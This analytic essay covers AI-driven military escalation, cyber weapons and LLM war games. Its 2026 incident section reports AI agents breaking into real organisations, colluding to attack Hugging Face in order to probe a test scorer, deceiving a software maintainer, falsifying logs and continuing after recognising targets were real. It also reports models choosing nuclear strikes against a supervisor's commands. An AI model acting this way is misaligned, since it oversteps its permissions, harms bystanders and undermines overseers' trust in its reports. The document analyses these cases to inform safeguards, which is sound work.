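No known war has started this way. A 2020 RAND paper argues that autonomous weapons would make crises between the United States and Russia more likely to escalate, but such arguments rest on reasoning and analogy. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a US research organisation, says in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that there are still too few concrete scenarios of how AI errors could trigger or escalate a war. He wants them worked out before there is "a terrible price" to pay. The bookseller case shows that two harmless rules can combine into a runaway loop, and the flash crash shows that this can happen among professionals with a great deal to lose. Neither case shows how likely such a loop is between armed forces.

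### Substitutes for a trading pause

A limit on automatic return fire is the closest military equivalent of the maximum price the booksellers lacked, because a force can adopt it without the enemy's consent. The boats in the strait could shoot down incoming missiles on their own but need a person's approval to fire at the boat that launched them. Destroying a missile is much less likely to trigger return fire from the other side's software than destroying a boat. Altmann and Sauer note that some defensive systems can already target the source of incoming fire, and this is the function to restrict. Another option is to cap automatic return fire, for instance at two shots, after which a person must approve any more.

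Any need for approval slows the response, or prevents it if the link fails. A navy could accept this risk more easily for uncrewed boats than for a ship with 300 people on board, which suggests tighter limits for the boats.

Ships that stay farther apart have more time to respond to an attack. With the same missile, a distance of 30 km gives 100 seconds of warning instead of seven, enough for a prepared officer to approve or refuse a response. But navies often sail close to each other on purpose, to assert a claim or follow a submarine, and some straits are too narrow for ships to stay 30 km apart.

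Some rules for close encounters already exist. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on how their warships and aircraft should behave near each other at sea, and banned simulated attacks. The United States and China have Rules of Behavior for Safety of Air and Maritime Encounters. Their officers reviewed how these rules were working at a meeting in Shanghai that ended on 20 November 2026, according to *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times. The article does not mention autonomous craft.

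An incident agreement for uncrewed craft would have to replace some of the judgement that existing rules leave to captains. A captain may recognise that an approaching boat has a steering fault, but software needs a signal or a threshold. The agreement could require uncrewed craft to identify themselves, keep a minimum distance and leave targeting radar off in peacetime. Each side could check this by watching the other's boats. Neither side could check the other's rules for opening fire without inspecting its software, which no navy is likely to allow because a copy would help the enemy find weaknesses. An update could also change those rules overnight. It therefore makes sense to start with conduct both sides can observe. Neither government appears to have announced such an agreement by late November 2026.

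Hotlines act more slowly. On 25 September 2026 the White House said that the United States and China would set up a communication channel for AI incidents, AFP reported in Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). The announcement gave no starting date and did not specify which incidents would justify using the channel or what information the two sides would share, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). On 10 November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, still described it as a plan, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026).

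In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, says the channel would first need each government to require its major AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other, and would probably need technical staff for the job. His example of a trigger is an AI agent that breaks into websites in the other country. Experts have mostly discussed the channel with civilian systems in mind, so it may not cover a clash between naval boats. The two armed forces hold separate talks on crisis communication, including a round in Washington on 2 and 3 November.

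Even a working hotline could not stop a seven-second exchange of fire, but it might help leaders in the following hours to treat the clash as an accident. They would need to believe what they heard, and a government that had attacked on purpose would also claim an accident. The researcher Christopher LaRoche raises this problem about AI agents that get into sensitive infrastructure. Quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, he writes that it is unclear how either country would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way. Logs from the boats might help, but they would also reveal how the weapons work. Regular contact before a crisis may make such assurances easier to believe, and *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) calls in its title for "a habit of talking".

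Other measures would give leaders more time to decide. The simplest is to keep people in charge of the larger decisions. After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reported only that Xi had called for the two countries to keep AI under human control. VOA points out that no written statement from the talks contains the agreement. The word "major" also matters, because a boat returning fire on its own might not count as a major action, even if its shots start the crisis.

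A force can also reduce the pressure on its own leaders. If a navy keeps its most valuable ships away from the strait and could lose all ten boats without serious harm, its government can wait a day for the evidence. If the boats protect an aircraft carrier an hour's sail away, the government may feel that it has only minutes. Nuclear forces face a more severe version of this problem. Planners can gain time by choosing where to place autonomous weapons and what depends on them, even without an agreement with the other side.

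## Cyber weapons and AI agents: effects outside the intended target

A cyber weapon is software that disrupts or damages computers and the equipment they control. It can end up on machines its makers have never heard of, whereas a missile boat can only hit what is within range of its missiles. Stuxnet and NotPetya both reached such machines, although neither could learn. In 2026, AI agents, which use a language model to choose their own steps towards a goal, got into organisations that nobody had told them to attack.

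### Stuxnet and NotPetya

Security researchers discovered Stuxnet in 2010, at least a year after its release. IEEE Spectrum describes it as an American and Israeli weapon against Iran's uranium enrichment programme, though neither government has officially acknowledged it. The security company Symantec reported in February 2011 that Stuxnet searched each computer for a particular Siemens program and then for one specific set-up of industrial controllers. It altered the controllers only if it found that set-up. On other computers it mostly just copied itself.

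By 29 September 2010 Symantec had counted about 100,000 computers infected with Stuxnet, about 60 per cent of them in Iran and the rest spread over more than 150 other countries. The true total was higher, because the count covered only machines that could contact Stuxnet's control servers. Symantec traced about 12,000 infections back to ten initial ones, in five organisations with a presence in Iran. It said the spread beyond those organisations was probably "collateral damage", which the attackers may have accepted in order to reach a computer with no internet connection. The American oil company Chevron was also infected, and one of its managers said he doubted that the US government had realised how far Stuxnet had spread.

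NotPetya appeared in Ukraine on 27 June 2017 and reached firms around the world within hours. It looked like ransomware, which locks data until the victim pays, but paying could not recover the data. Unlike Stuxnet, it did not check for a specific target before doing damage, so it harmed whatever computers it could enter. Microsoft reported at the time that more than 12,500 machines in Ukraine had encountered it and that it had infected computers in 64 other countries. The Danish shipping company Maersk estimated its loss at $200 million to $300 million, and Tom Bossert, a former White House adviser, later put the total at more than $10 billion. In February 2018 the British and American governments blamed the Russian military, but Russia denied responsibility. The Russian oil company Rosneft had also reported an attack on its servers on the day NotPetya appeared.

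The number of infections is a poor measure of harm. Stuxnet spread very widely, but most of its accidental victims had to do little more than remove it, because its makers had restricted the damage it could do separately from how far it could spread.

### Networks the makers have never seen

In the ICRC's terms, both weapons, like the landmine, had a predictable process and an unpredictable outcome. An engineer with the code could say what Stuxnet would do on any given computer, but nobody could list the computers it would reach. That depended on which firms shared a network with a supplier, who carried a memory stick between offices and which machines lacked the latest security updates.

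Small differences in these conditions can greatly change how far a cyber weapon spreads. The version of Stuxnet that the attackers released in March 2010 accounts for 69 per cent of the infections Symantec traced. The April version was almost identical, and the attackers put it into the same organisation, among others, but it spread much less. Symantec suggests that the March version may have started in a department with looser security, although the sample may be misleading.

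Planners will struggle to predict how many computers a self-spreading cyber weapon will infect, because a small change in its rate of spread can change the total greatly. If each infected computer infects 0.9 others on average, one initial infection leads to 10 in total, which is 1/(1 − 0.9). If the average is 0.99, the total is 100. Above 1, the number can keep growing until the weapon runs out of vulnerable computers. A planner who misjudged the average by a tenth could therefore misjudge the total by a factor of ten or far more.

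Limiting each step of a cyber weapon's spread does little to limit its total spread. Stuxnet deleted itself from a memory stick after infecting three computers, but each of those computers could infect new sticks. If each infected computer led to three new infections, the tenth round alone would add 59,049 (3^10).

Some of the harm falls on people whose computers the weapon never touches. When a shipping company's booking system fails, lorries queue outside its ports and factories wait for parts. To predict these effects, the attacker would have to know how the company works as well as how its network is built.

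### Three disclosures in the summer of 2026

Stuxnet's developers specified in advance what counted as a target. An AI agent decides this while it operates, so the systems it might harm depend on its judgement as well as on what it can reach through the network.

The American AI company Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which its models could have obtained internet access. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of them, the models broke into the real systems of three organisations. Their task was to retrieve hidden information in a fictional scenario. Anthropic had told them that everything was a simulation and that they had no internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding with the firm that provided the tests. The earliest incidents took place in April. By 30 July Anthropic had managed to reach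 two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

A much larger incident took place at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company was testing how well its agents could find and exploit weaknesses in software. Each agent was supposed to work alone and without internet access. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, sent a small team to OpenAI to investigate. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had made contact with one another and about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. They ran their own code on dozens of its servers and obtained some private data. In the following week, agents also gained full control of a research cluster at OpenAI.

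The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave its agents internet access. Its *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to deceive the maintainer of a public software project into accepting malicious code. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

### Good at the task, wrong about the target

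The agents in these incidents were often good at breaking into systems, but they made different kinds of mistakes about what they were breaking into.

Anthropic's Mythos 5 mistook the real internet for a simulation. Early in its written reasoning, it noted that its plan would be a genuine attack if this were the real internet. It then concluded that it was still in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026, which it took as a sign of staging. Malicious software that it put online ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company that the model did not know existed, and the model went on to enter more of that company's systems. It had not decided to attack the company and reached it only through a connection it did not know about.

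Anthropic's older Opus 4.7 attacked a real company in four runs because the fictional company in the exercise had the same name as the real company's website. In all four, the model's reasoning eventually recognised that the system was real, but the model did not stop. In two of them, it decided that the real company must be part of the exercise. A third model, built for internal research, stopped when it concluded that its target was real, but it had already broken in. Anthropic warns against reading much into this difference because the three incidents were not a controlled comparison.

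METR found that some of OpenAI's agents joined the attack despite recognising that it was outside their task. An earlier account in Fortune (2026) had said that the agents may not even have considered their work cheating. In one case that OpenAI describes, an agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO", as if that agent could authorise it. Other agents refused to take part.

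OpenAI's agents also misjudged what the attack would gain them. Many already had the answers, but thought that the test's automatic scorer would check how they had got them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this, so the attack did not improve their scores. Earlier cases showed that a proxy objective can leave out what the owner cares about, but in this case the agents did not know what the proxy was.

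None of this was a military operation, and the figures are a poor guide to how often a military agent would go out of bounds. Anthropic's six runs are about one in 23,500, while AISI's ten are about one in 12. Different conditions probably explain much of the gap. AISI's agents all had internet access, and some had instructions that wrongly made the task look impossible without going out of bounds. At OpenAI, 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another had never been solved by any of the company's models. METR's evidence is also incomplete, because its team spent six days at OpenAI and left much of the reading to AI tools that it calls often unreliable.

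An armed force would presumably define its targets more carefully than these tests did. But it would also have to remove some of the protections in commercial models, because they would stop an agent from breaking into networks. OpenAI found that its models were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in this kind of test when they ran with the settings it uses for ChatGPT.

### What an attacker can say in advance

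Gunners have tables showing how close a shell is likely to land, but planners have no equivalent for the chance that a cyber weapon will spread beyond its target network. Suppose they expect $1 million of damage if the weapon stays in that network and $1 billion if it escapes. The average damage is about $11 million if the chance of escape is 1 per cent, and about $51 million if it is 5 per cent. Nearly all of the estimate therefore depends on a probability that nobody has measured. Trials in a sealed network cannot measure it, because the weapon has no way to escape.

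Effects outside the intended target are a legal problem as well as a practical one. In an armed conflict, attackers must weigh expected civilian harm against the military advantage. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions also prohibits indiscriminate attacks, including those whose effects the attacker cannot limit as the law requires.

In the Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black*, William Boothby, a former deputy director of the Royal Air Force's legal services, asks whether good test results are enough if nobody can explain how an AI system turns data into decisions. The system may have reached the right answers for the wrong reasons, and the same logic could later produce a disastrous one. When several AI systems are linked, people may be able to explain each of them but not what they do together. Boothby expects states to demand more trust in a system where mistakes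 would do more harm. He accepts that people make mistakes too, but says others can usually understand a person's mistake and learn from it, which may not be possible in time with an AI system, or at all.

Being able to explain a weapon's behaviour does not mean being able to direct it. Analysts could explain what each part of NotPetya's code did, but the malware was still indiscriminate. Anthropic could read Opus 4.7's own explanation of why it carried on against a real company, but that did not help the company. An explanation is useful if it helps people foresee which targets the agent will choose next. For an agent that can reach external networks, a legal reviewer would learn more by asking what stops it from acting when it has chosen the wrong target.

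### What a defender can infer

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July 2026. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) said that an autonomous AI system had carried out the entire attack, and that the company did not know which model was behind it and had informed the police. Five days later, OpenAI said that the agents were its own. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face's chief executive strongly believed that there had been no malicious intent, although the two companies' first accounts did not match.

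OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face on 11 July, but the company did not make the connection until 20 July. One of its teams had seen some of the agents' unauthorised activity in late May, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company failed to act on several warning signs. If Hugging Face had asked on 17 July whether OpenAI was responsible, OpenAI would probably have said no in good faith. Two companies in the same industry can recover from such a mistake, but if a defence ministry denied an intrusion on Monday and admitted it on Friday as an accident, a rival government would have good reason to think that the ministry had lied at least once.

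An accident can leave the same traces as an attack. Hugging Face found that an intruder had stolen credentials and moved through several of its internal systems over a weekend, as a foreign intelligence service might. Asking who stood to gain, as investigators often do, would not have helped much, because hardly anyone would have guessed that the intruder was trying to find out how a test was scored.

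Deliberate attacks can also look like something else. Stuxnet hid its changes from the equipment's operators, so its sabotage could look like a fault, and NotPetya resembled ordinary crime.

OpenAI supported its account by giving METR's team access and about 1,300 records of what individual agents had done and reasoned. An armed force would find it very hard to offer a rival the same. Even complete records might not settle whether an account is true, since METR found that agents had successfully falsified parts of about 7 per cent of the records it evaluated, though only on a small scale. A force that wants others to believe its logs should store them where the agent cannot reach them.

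### How far the available limits go

Among these cases, Stuxnet's target condition did the most to limit harm, because it described the target in such technical detail that other installations were very unlikely to match. Opus 4.7 had only a company name to go on, which is a much weaker condition. But writing a condition as precise as Stuxnet's requires detailed intelligence about the target. Symantec thought that Stuxnet's makers must first have obtained the installation's design documents.

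The simplest condition to place on an agent is an instruction about which systems it may touch. Anthropic thinks a clear instruction would probably have kept its models off the internet. It would not have been enough for OpenAI's agents, some of which recognised the boundary and crossed it. AISI is therefore adding controls to its test networks to restrict where an agent can connect, whatever the agent decides. Such controls are harder to use in an attack, because the force must already know which machines to allow, and an agent is most useful in a network the force knows little about.

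An expiry date limits how long a weapon can spread. Schneier on Security, a blog by the security technologist Bruce Schneier, reports that Stuxnet was programmed to stop spreading and delete itself on 24 June 2012. That was three years after the earliest copy Symantec found, so the date mainly prevented a long aftermath. An expiry date would have made much difference to NotPetya only if it had fallen within hours of the release.

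Agents are easier to stop than cyber weapons in one respect, because they usually run on their owner's computers. AISI ended all its runs within an hour of the alert. But anything an agent leaves elsewhere can remain after it stops, and AISI found later agents using accounts and material left by an earlier one. The owner's computers should also enforce the agent's end date, since the agent may doubt that the date it sees is correct.

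Rehearsing in isolation shows whether a weapon works, but not where else it will spread. Symantec supposed that Stuxnet's makers had tested their code on a copy of the target's equipment, and that the whole job might have taken five to ten core developers six months. Tests on a copy of an Iranian installation could not have shown them that the worm would reach Chevron. Rehearsals can also cause harm themselves, as they did in the 2026 incidents, all of which began as rehearsals. Anthropic says that it and its partner could have prevented or reduced the harm by checking every route to the internet before the tests and watching the logs during them.

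OpenAI had software that monitors its agents' written reasoning, but had not switched it on for these tests. The company estimates that the software's current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. For the most severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. AISI noticed its incident through a general security alert, three days after the behaviour began.

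Attackers need a connection to monitor a cyber weapon, and they cannot count on having one. Stuxnet's target computer was probably cut off from the internet, so its makers put everything it needed into the program and could neither watch nor recall it there. A force can keep its agents to networks where it can follow and stop them, but this rules out some of the most valuable targets. Otherwise it has to assume that it cannot control an agent after release, and set the agent's limits beforehand.

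Notifying the victims is the last resort, and it was slow even for organisations that wanted to do it. Anthropic had identified all three incidents by 24 July and began notifying those affected on 27 July, but was still trying to reach one of them three days later. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, AISI briefed the UK's National Cyber Security Centre on the day of discovery and worked with the software platform GitHub to remove what the agent had left there. The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to log such incidents routinely and let independent researchers investigate or review the worst ones.

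An armed force has a strong reason to keep quiet about a cyber weapon that has spread beyond its target, because a warning that helps a bystander such as Chevron remove the weapon also helps the enemy remove it. If the people who planned the operation decide whether to give a warning only after the weapon has spread, they will be inclined to wait. The force could prepare a technical description of the weapon before using it, and name an official outside the operation who must release the description once infections pass a set number or reach a hospital. A security company or a national cyber centre could publish the description without saying where it came from. The description would have to be public, because a warning sent over a hotline between two governments would not reach a shipping company in a third country.

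## War games with people and with language models

No two major powers have been through a crisis in which both relied heavily on autonomous weapons or AI advisers, so researchers stage such crises as war games. Players act as governments or commanders. They choose what to do, an umpire or a computer works out the results, and they choose again.

A war game can show how players come to make their choices under a given set of rules. If players keep firing first, the designer can ask them why, change a rule and see whether they stop. But if three games in ten end in war, that does not mean the chance of a real war is 30 per cent, because the designer has already decided that there will be a crisis, who takes part and what they can do.

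Games can also surprise their designers. In RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), the war-game designer Yuna Wong recalls a remark by the strategist Thomas Schelling that even very intelligent people cannot list the things that have not occurred to them. One game may be enough to reveal something no one had thought of, but finding out how often it happens takes many games under the same rules. An article in War on the Rocks calls such repeated games analytic games and compares them to scientific experiments.

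### RAND's game with thinking machines

Wong and her colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, ran a war game for *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). It was set in a future in which China dominated its region and the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance it. All four countries had AI and autonomous systems. The researchers wanted to know whether decisions made at machine speed would make a conflict escalate just as fast.

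Players could choose how much autonomy to give their systems, and they used the settings to signal resolve. If a navy switches its boats to automatic fire, the enemy can no longer hope that an officer will hesitate, but the navy also loses the officer's judgment, which might have prevented a clash.

The researchers had speculated that robots might destroy each other without anybody caring much, but the conflict escalated until people died. Wong says it was "a different game after that". The machines escalated in ways the players did not expect and could not manage. RAND blames the speed of the systems and calls the result inadvertent escalation, in which a side acts deliberately but does not mean to escalate the conflict. Accidental escalation, by contrast, starts with an unintended event, such as a misfire.

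RAND also concludes that crewed systems may deter better than uncrewed ones. A plausible reason is that an enemy who sinks a ship with 300 people on board can expect a war, while one who sinks a drone may face only a protest. RAND thinks machines will probably be worse than people at understanding human signals, especially signals of de-escalation. One game could not test this judgement about future systems.

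All of this comes from a single game, in a report that RAND calls exploratory. With other players or another umpire, the same crisis might have ended without a death. The game gives planners good reason to look for the same problem in their own plans, but they can't tell from it how often the problem would occur.

### Language models as players

Researchers can run many more games if language models replace human players. Armed forces are also starting to use these models as advisers. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) lists several American projects, including Defense Llama, a version of Meta's Llama 3 that Scale AI adapted to suggest courses of action, and Thunderforge, a pilot project to draft plans and test them in automated war games under human oversight. According to Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), nobody proposes that language models should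 make nuclear decisions, but the models may well influence the people who do.

*Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes an early set of games. In each run, one model played eight countries for 14 simulated days. Every day the countries chose from 27 actions, ranging from negotiations to nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, from three starting points: a neutral situation, an invasion and a cyberattack. They ran each simulation ten times and scored every action, from −2 for steps such as disarmament to 60 for nuclear escalation.

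All five models escalated at first, none de-escalated over the course of a simulation, and the researchers found no pattern that predicted the escalations. A base version of GPT-4, the only model not trained on human ratings of its answers, escalated the most. Peaceful actions were still more common than escalation, as Fujimoto and Benz (2026) point out in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, and violent or nuclear actions were rare.

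Those five models are now mainly of historical interest, but Fujimoto and Benz report that Xu and colleagues found similar behaviour in 12 newer models in 2025. Better reasoning did not remove the risk, and models sometimes launched nuclear strikes even against a supervisor's commands.

Neither result shows whether people would have done better. *Human vs. Machine* (2024), by Max Lamparth and colleagues, compared language models with 107 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The American side had a new AI weapon near Taiwan, and players decided, among other things, whether the weapon should fire automatically or only help with aiming. They then learned that the president had chosen automatic fire and that a misfire had caused Chinese casualties. Finally, they recommended a response.

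The first version of the study reports considerable agreement between people and models, but also significant differences. Payne summarises the work more starkly, saying the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and highly sensitive to how the researchers framed the scenario. The two descriptions are compatible, because a model can agree with experts on most questions and still differ on a decision that leads to war.

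In another game about Taiwan, the human players were more aggressive than the AI advisers. According to the National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024), a human team playing the US National Security Council threatened force, used offensive cyber operations, imposed wider sanctions and escorted merchant ships through the strait. The AI advisers' recommendations were more reactive and defensive. The two comparisons used different rules and models, so neither refutes the other, but together they make it hard to claim that language models are generally more warlike than people.

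### Fewer than fifty extra words

Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, repeated the neutral version of Rivera and colleagues' game with Mistral-7B, a small public model, and looked for simple ways to reduce escalation. In some runs they lowered the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice of each word is. In others they kept the temperature at 1.0 and added fewer than 50 words to a prompt of about 1,800.

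One addition summarised research on escalation. The other two were instructions for the model to write private thoughts before acting, one about balancing its objectives against unwanted reactions and the other about how to de-escalate. The researchers ran each version ten times.

| Version | Average escalation score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, temperature 1.0 | 6.37 | |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | −38% |
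| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | −48% |
| Summary of research added | about 5.9 | −8% |
| Thoughts on objectives and risks | 4.61 | −28% |
| Thoughts on de-escalation | 2.76 | −57% |

Information about escalation made little difference, while an instruction to think about de-escalation more than halved the score. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. They deliberately chose a model with little safety training to make the test hard. But they used only one model and one starting point, and their score did not measure whether the countries achieved their aims, so a country that gave way on everything would have scored very well.

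Drinkall ran 90 simulations, set in three regions, to see which targets GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 would attack. All three models selected civilian objects as targets, which the law of war prohibits. Llama did so an average of 3.47 times per simulation and Gemini 0.90 times. A score for the civilian harm that the models accepted rose from 16.5 in early turns to 27.7 in late ones, an increase that a single-question test would miss. Drinkall concludes that a force that chooses a model also chooses a level of legal and moral risk, but he does not claim to predict how specially adapted military systems would behave.

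### Payne's nuclear crises

Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely inspired by the Cold War. In each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next action, and then announced an intention and chose an action. The action could differ from the announced intention. Both sides moved at the same time.

The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war. Payne gave each action a number but showed the models only the descriptions. Returning to the starting positions counted as 0, all-out conventional war as 100, a limited nuclear strike as 450 and strategic nuclear war as 1,000.

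In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, and in 16 the conflict reached threats of strategic nuclear attack. Strategic nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme action, and a random accident built into the simulation raised it to the maximum. No model chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession.

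Nine games had no deadline other than a 40-turn limit, and 12 had a deadline of between 12 and 20 turns. The win counts in the table exclude games that a model played against itself.

| Model | Wins and losses, no deadline | Wins and losses, deadline | Average action, no deadline | Average action, deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6–0 | 2–4 | 187 | 198 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0–4 | 6–2 | 78 | 200 |
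| Gemini 3 Flash | 1–3 | 3–5 | 183 | 180 |

Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behaviour more than any other model's. It rarely used nuclear weapons in games without a deadline, but used them in every game with one. In a contest for mineral deposits, its reasoning on the last turn was that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but that the alternative was "certain strategic defeat". A safety test without a deadline would have greatly understated how often this model uses nuclear weapons when it faces one.

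Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the rest of the scenario. In one scenario with a deadline, the models were told that their government faced destruction and that "all options must be considered". In another, they were told that the side that struck first would probably survive. The models may have been responding to these statements as much as to the deadline.

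### Average, variation and wording

Reports of these games often merge three findings that create different problems for a planner: models escalate on average, the same model behaves differently in identical runs, and its behaviour depends strongly on wording.

The average depends heavily on which models are playing. In one of Payne's scenarios, GPT-5.2 played against itself for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear warnings. In the same scenario, a game between Claude and Gemini reached threats against cities and ended in 16 turns. The claim that language models escalate is therefore too broad to plan with. But if tests show that a particular model used as an adviser recommends force more often than experienced officers do, its users can allow for that.

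An average can also hide differences between runs. Suppose one model scores 6 in each of ten runs, while another scores 0 in nine runs and 60 in the tenth. Both average 6, but only the second model has launched a nuclear attack. Elbaum and Panter found that scores for a country ranged from about 1 to 12 when they repeated the game at a temperature of 1.0, and from about 1 to 5 at 0.01. A staff officer who asks a model for advice only once will see one result and cannot tell whether it is typical.

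Planners can reduce this problem by asking the model the same question many times or by lowering its temperature. A low temperature makes the advice more repeatable, which is useful for testing, but it also makes every headquarters using the model more likely to get the same bad advice.

Rare actions are hard to rule out with so few runs. Elbaum and Panter's original version produced an average of 0.08 nuclear actions per country in each simulation, or about six in total over ten runs with eight countries. The version with thoughts on de-escalation produced none, which is encouraging. But if the true chance of a nuclear action were one in ten per run, ten runs would still produce none 35 per cent of the time (0.9^10). Payne's games provide even less evidence about variation between runs, because he generally played each pairing in a given scenario only once.

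For a planner, sensitivity to wording matters most. A force can measure a model's average escalation score and its variation in advance, but only for the prompts it has tested. A real crisis will bring intelligence reports, translations and enemy statements that nobody has seen before. If fewer than 50 words can halve the score, another 50 may double it, and the person who writes them may not notice. A drone's classifier has the same problem with unfamiliar paint, but a model used as an adviser will receive new input in every crisis.

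Lowering the temperature doesn't solve this. Elbaum and Panter describe a study by Jensen and colleagues that put 400 geopolitical scenarios to seven models at a temperature of 0. The answers still varied with the country a model represented, and were most aggressive when that country was the United States or Britain. An enemy may also be able to supply some of the wording, since a public ultimatum would probably end up in the text that the other side's adviser reads.

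The model's advice should take account of facts such as a deadline, as a good human adviser's would. Planners need to find out whether the advice also changes when only the phrasing does. They could describe the same situation in 20 ways and compare the answers. If the model recommends a blockade for 18 of the descriptions, the recommendation probably rests on the facts, but if it does so for only 11, the staff should not rely on it. The force should also keep the standing instructions under version control, since changing a sentence in them can matter as much as replacing the model.

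### Can an invented crisis tell planners anything?

The most serious objection to these games is that their rules bias the results towards escalation. Ten of Payne's 30 actions involve nuclear weapons or threats to use them, so a player choosing at random would pick one a third of the time. In the game by Rivera and colleagues, the most peaceful action scores −2 and the most violent 60, so random play would almost certainly produce a positive average score.

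The models never chose a concession in about 650 decisions. Payne's menu cannot fully explain this, because 8 of its 30 options were concessions, so random play would have produced one about 27 per cent of the time. His scoring probably explains more. Each turn, the side that took the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead won the game. Strategic threats counted for much less until one side had used a nuclear weapon. The models were not given the numbers, but they were shown how the territory changed.

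Payne treats GPT-5.2's defeats in games without a deadline as support for the theory that the side more willing to escalate gains an advantage. However, the game's design largely gave that side the advantage. His results are better evidence of how the models behave when escalation brings an advantage than of whether it would do so in a real crisis.

The low stakes of a war game are a bigger problem with human players than with language models. People know that they can go home afterwards, so even the experts in *Human vs. Machine* are only a rough guide to what a president would do. A model has nothing at stake, since no one dies in the simulation and it has no reason to fear a war as Kennedy and Khrushchev did in 1962. But a real crisis would also reach the model as text, and it might not recognise the difference. Anthropic's Mythos 5 attacked real systems because it had concluded that they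 were part of a simulation.

Newer models have already replaced all those in these studies, and a military version may have had further training. Escalation appeared in several generations of models, which suggests that it isn't limited to one early model, but the studies don't show how strong the tendency is in the model that a particular force intends to use. To find out, the force would have to test that model with the instructions and kinds of reports it will receive in service, and repeat the tests after every update.

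The lack of a human baseline is harder to answer. Without one, nobody can tell whether a model is reckless or the scenario would make anyone reckless. Payne compares his models with the historical record, in which no state has used a nuclear weapon since 1945. But he points out that the record is short and nobody has tested human restraint in the conditions he gave his models. The obvious remedy is to have officers and officials play exactly the same games. This would be expensive but worthwhile, because any difference between people and models might otherwise be discovered only in a crisis.

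### Signals that a machine can recognise

A threat, a pause or a concession works only if the other side recognises it as one. When both sides use machines, people have to interpret machines as well as each other, and machines have to interpret both people and other machines. A signal may be understood in one of these cases and missed in another.

A navy in a disputed strait might order its uncrewed boats to stop for an hour as a gesture of restraint. Officers on the other side may understand the gesture, but it could still make a clash more likely because of how their software responds. Their boats' software may detect only that the targets have stopped and are easier to hit. Their planning software may attribute the drop in activity to a fuel shortage and recommend an attack while the shortage lasts.

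The autonomy settings in RAND's game have a similar weakness when used as signals. The enemy can see a warship leave port, but a boat that switches to automatic fire looks the same as before. The government would have to announce the change, and the other side would have to believe it. The enemy's software might receive no sign of the change.

Payne's simulation made signals unusually easy to recognise. Models declared their intentions in fixed terms, and their opponents later saw a list showing whether each action had matched its signal. Even so, explicit threats of the form "if you do this, we will do that" rarely seemed to work. Opponents de-escalated on the next turn after 27 per cent of 285 such threats.

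This figure alone doesn't measure the effect of a threat, which is the difference between how often opponents de-escalated after one and how often they would have done so without one. GPT-5.2 also made 241 of the 285 threats and often failed to carry them out, so a low response may show that its opponents had learned to ignore them.

Recognizing that an opponent might be hiding an attack was also not enough to produce an accurate forecast. In one game, Gemini wrote that GPT-5.2's pattern of "crying wolf" might hide preparations for a strategic strike, but still predicted that GPT-5.2 would only make a nuclear threat. The game ended in strategic nuclear war.

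The design of the receiving system can also make some signals count for more than others. Payne gave each model a record of its opponent's last five turns. Major betrayals, in which an opponent did something far more violent than it had announced, could stay on record for ten turns or more. Payne did this to imitate human memory, but he did not extend the record for gestures of restraint. An important concession would therefore disappear from the record after five turns, while an earlier betrayal could still be there. An armed force could unintentionally build the same bias into a real system, for example by storing every hostile act in a database of threats and keeping no record of restraint.

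According to one description in Payne's paper, each side sees the other's signal only in the following turn, along with the action. If so, a signal could not warn the opponent about the move it accompanied, although a conditional threat could still affect the next one.

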